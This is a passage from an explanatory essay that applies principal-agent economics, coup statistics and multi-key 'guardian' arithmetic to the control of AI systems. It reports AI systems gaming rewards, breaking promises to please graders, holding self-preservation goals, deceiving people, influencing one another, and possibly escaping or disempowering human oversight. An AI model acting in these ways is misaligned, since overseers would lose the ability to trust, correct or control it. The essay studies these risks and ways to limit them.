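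The problem also arises when AIs delegate work to each other. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites evidence that language models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and will deceive people or other models. It argues that some terms AI researchers recently coined describe ideas economists had already defined.

### Contracts with gaps

An ideal contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that real contracts never come close to this because people can't foresee everything, writing it all down would take too long, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas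 are rotten.

They think the rewards that developers give AIs have gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. Stronger rewards can make this worse. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, developers might get a more considerate self-driving car by rewarding speed less, because they can't measure courtesy to other drivers nearly as well.

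For some of these cases, economists propose selling the firm to the agent. A manager who owns the business gains from everything that makes it more valuable, whether or not a contract mentions it. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that the equivalent for an AI would be to give it people's true values as its reward. Developers could do that only if they had already solved alignment.

People mostly manage with incomplete contracts because society enforces norms that the contracts leave out. If a robot is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room and a vase is in the way, it will knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker paid only for moving the boxes will walk around it, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AIs that can predict what a community would condemn and weigh that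 against their reward. They don't want developers to give AIs a fixed list of norms, because what people condemn depends on the situation. If the boxes contained equipment for treating injured people, nobody would care about the vase.

Today's language models are fairly good at predicting what people would condemn, but it's less clear that expecting condemnation deters them. The late version of o3, for example, usually broke its promise when it believed a grader would reward doing so. The worker's shame is also part of her character. Norms therefore help most with agents who already care what others think, and they can't fully replace good values.

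### What economics can predict about AI

Paul Christiano has described a future in which AIs that seek influence get better at satisfying whatever standards people apply, until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this doesn't fit the large literature on human agents. In that literature's models, the gains agents make at their principals' expense, known as agency rents, are usually modest. Hanson thinks anyone who expects AIs to be radically different has to argue for it.

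In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong replied that human agents do betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. In his view, Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop powerful AIs from abusing their position, and he doesn't think we can count on that.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) looked for models that resemble the situation people worry about with AI. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, but many stories about AI disasters depend on an action that people didn't foresee. In one by Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to make the oceans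 less acidic, and it invents a catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A model that assumes people know about the catalyst can't be used to estimate how likely such a surprise is.

Agency rents also don't measure what agents do with their gains. An employee who saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer may have collected only a small rent. In Christiano's scenario, AIs might likewise gain resources through ordinary rents and later use them against people.

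Hanson objected that every theory makes assumptions, and that ordinary principals are also unaware of many things. Carlier and Davidson agreed that an awareness gap far larger than any between people counts somewhat against the scenario, since it departs from past experience. They added that such a gap follows fairly naturally if AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent than people. Hanson's argument is therefore somewhat persuasive for AIs about as capable as humans, but two papers are very little evidence about principals who are much less capable than their agents.

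At Hanson's suggestion, Carlier and Davidson also considered unusual historical cases that might resemble a powerful AI. They thought rulers killed by their own guards might be a closer match than employers and employees. In AD 193, for example, the Praetorian Guard murdered the Roman emperor Pertinax and auctioned off the throne. Modern armies can also turn on the governments they serve, and researchers have counted how often they do.

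### Coups since 1950

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting leader. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 attempt by Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne exclude revolutions, foreign invasions and plots that were never carried out, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. They used news reports and 14 earlier datasets to identify 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded.

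Their updated data to October 2023, reported in VOA's *By The Numbers*, include 492 attempts, 245 of them successful. Latin America had 146 attempts and Europe 17. Africa had the most, with 220:

| Period | Attempts in Africa | Successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950–1959 | 6 | 3 |
| 1960–1969 | 41 | 25 |
| 1970–1979 | 42 | 18 |
| 1980–1989 | 39 | 22 |
| 1990–1999 | 39 | 16 |
| 2000–2009 | 22 | 8 |
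| 2010–2019 | 17 | 8 |
| 2020–October 2023 | 14 | 9 |

The Hindu calculates from the same data that there were 12.3 coup attempts a year worldwide in the 1960s, but only 22 in all of the 2010s. There were then 14 between January 2020 and July 2023, or about four a year. According to UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026), soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in 2025 but failed in Benin. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, against a general who had himself come to power in 2023. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that soldiers fought across the capital for several hours before the defence ministry said its forces had regained control.

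Coup totals depend on the definition used. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. A separate dataset still shows the same fall and partial recovery in Africa. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023) reports that at the peak in the 1960s, nearly 30% of African states had experienced a coup attempt in the previous two years. That share was below 2% in 2018 and 13% at the end of 2022.

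Researchers partly attribute the earlier decline in coups to outside pressure. After the Cold War, donors could more easily make aid depend on democratic reform, and international organisations began to punish coups with sanctions. Coups now happen mostly in very poor countries, but poverty doesn't make them inevitable. Chin and Kirkpatrick list Malawi and Tanzania among the nine African countries that had avoided any coup attempt since independence.

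With about 195 countries, 22 attempts in a decade is roughly one per country every 90 years. That is impressive, since generals in most countries have the weapons to try at any time. But a lack of coups doesn't prove that an army is obedient. Argentina's military forced the cabinet to resign in 1959, and Powell and Thyne don't count this as a coup attempt because the president stayed. They also exclude leaders who seize extra powers for themselves. About half of all attempts succeed, which would be alarming if even one success were irreversible.

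Politicians have a more mixed record of leaving office after an election. The political scientist Adam Przeworski counted 544 changes of power through elections and 577 through coups between 1788 and 2008. He also found that once a country has changed its government through an election, it tends to do so more often, which suggests the practice becomes a habit.

### Failures that lasted

Guinea-Bissau has not acquired that habit. UNDP counts five successful coups and several failed ones there since independence in 1974. The country has had a constitution, courts and elections, but they have not settled who holds power. In early 2025, mediators from a West African regional body left after the authorities threatened to expel them. The Supreme Court later barred a leading opposition politician from the presidential election. In November, senior officers reportedly detained the president the day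 before officials were due to announce the results.

Institutions can also fail for decades in a rich, stable country with a free press, independent courts and health regulators, as they did with tobacco in the United States. In 1954 the main American tobacco companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers promising to put their customers' health first. In 1963 a lawyer at one of them wrote privately that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they believed it wasn't. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the industry had deceived the public about smoking for about 50 years.

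Many of those executives served their shareholders very well, so anyone who cites a company as an example of successful control has to specify whom the company serves. An AI that faithfully increased its owner's profits could harm everyone else in the same way. The deception also lasted because the companies knew more about their product than the people who were supposed to check them, and a superintelligence would have a much larger advantage in knowledge.

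### Five guardians

A coup needs many people to cooperate. In 1962, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take over and failed because he couldn't win enough support in the army. Dividing power makes abuse harder in the same way, by requiring more people to cooperate.

Suppose five guardians each hold a key to a vault, any three of them can open it, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If their corruption is independent, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

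10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. (There are ten ways to choose three corrupt guardians out of five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five.) A single guardian with the only key would be a 10% risk, so sharing the keys makes the vault more than ten times safer.

If the guardians are instead five copies of one AI model that has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the copies are either all corrupt or all honest, so the risk is 10% again. Increasing the number of guardians to nine, with five keys needed, lowers the risk to about 0.09% if they are independent, but leaves it at 10% if they are copies.

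Real guardians are somewhere in between. Suppose there is some chance that all five share the same character, as copies do, and that otherwise they are independent:

| Chance that all five share one character | Risk of abuse |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even a 10% chance that the guardians share a character doubles the risk. Human guardians can share one too, because officers train together and often have the same grievances. But copies of a model share every flaw, and a message that corrupts one will probably corrupt the others. The copies can also influence each other, as OpenAI's agents did during the attack on Hugging Face. Christiano's scenario ends with a "correlated automation failure" from which people can't recover.

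Developers can reduce this risk by having models from different companies check each other and by giving some of the keys to people or simple programs. The guardians still won't be fully independent, since most language models learn from similar text by similar methods.

Copies are safer when a single traitor could cause a disaster. If any one of the five guardians could open the vault alone, the risk would be 41% with independent guardians and 10% with copies. So whether developers should want variety depends on whether an AI would need help to do serious harm.

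### If institutions stop needing people

Humans staff all the institutions in these examples. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this is part of the reason institutions serve people at all. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxes, soldiers, officials and the cooperation of enough of the population. If AIs could provide the labour, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, people would lose much of their bargaining power.

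This could happen without any AI planning to seize control. Each company or ministry might replace people simply because AI was cheaper and rivals were doing the same. The changes would also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer depended on people could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This is the strongest objection to treating institutions as evidence about advanced AI, because institutions might not keep working as they do now.

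Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the ability to put it into practice. People might still have the vote, and with it the formal authority to dismiss a government, long after they had lost the real authority to do so.

Madagascar provides an example of what could be lost. In September 2025, young people began protesting about water and power cuts, and the government responded with curfews and soldiers. Two weeks later an army unit sided with the protesters, and the president left the country. An army of obedient machines would not have changed sides. (The unit then took power itself, so a human army's ability to disobey isn't always good for democracy.)

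Oil-rich states are a partial test of the argument, because they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Equatorial Guinea has earned billions from oil since the 1990s, but most of its people have remained poor under a president who took power in a coup in 1979. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has stayed democratic and shared the benefits widely. This suggests that good institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens at all.

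Another reply is that institutions already look after many people who don't work. Most rich countries support pensioners and disabled people, partly because voters and officials think they should. This is a good reason to doubt that bargaining power explains everything. But pensioners can vote, and they have children and friends whose work the economy needs. Nobody has observed a society in which almost everyone relied on such support instead of working.

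*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Chip factories and power stations need a functioning economy, so if AI undermined society, the resulting crisis might halt AI progress while people could still regain control. But the crisis could itself be terrible, and the argument no longer holds once AIs can keep the factories running without people.

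These replies suggest that the problem isn't inevitable, but none of them shows that it will solve itself. While governments still depend on people, people could make rules about who owns AI and who commands armed machines. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a reason to make these rules early.

### Safety without alignment

An agent that behaves well only because of guards and penalties isn't fully aligned, because its aims still differ from what people want. Institutions are therefore mainly evidence that people can be reasonably safe around agents whose aims they haven't aligned, as long as those agents can't overpower or outwit the whole system.

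An institution can still be better aligned than its members. A well-run hospital may serve its patients more reliably than its average employee would alone, and it is corrigible, since it accepts correction from courts and inspectors. Developers could aim for a similar system of many AIs and people instead of relying on the character of one AI.

But such a system can't work if most of its parts are untrustworthy. If each of the five guardians had a 60% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be 68%, so sharing the keys would be worse than trusting one guardian. Other safeguards also need honest people. Someone has to watch the camera footage and report what it shows, and judges have to refuse bribes. Dia's takeover failed because enough soldiers wouldn't support him.

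In today's institutions, ordinary people can keep powerful agents in check because they can understand and stop most of what those agents do. If superintelligent AIs did things that no human could follow, other AIs would have to do much of the checking, and people would need some reason to trust those other AIs.
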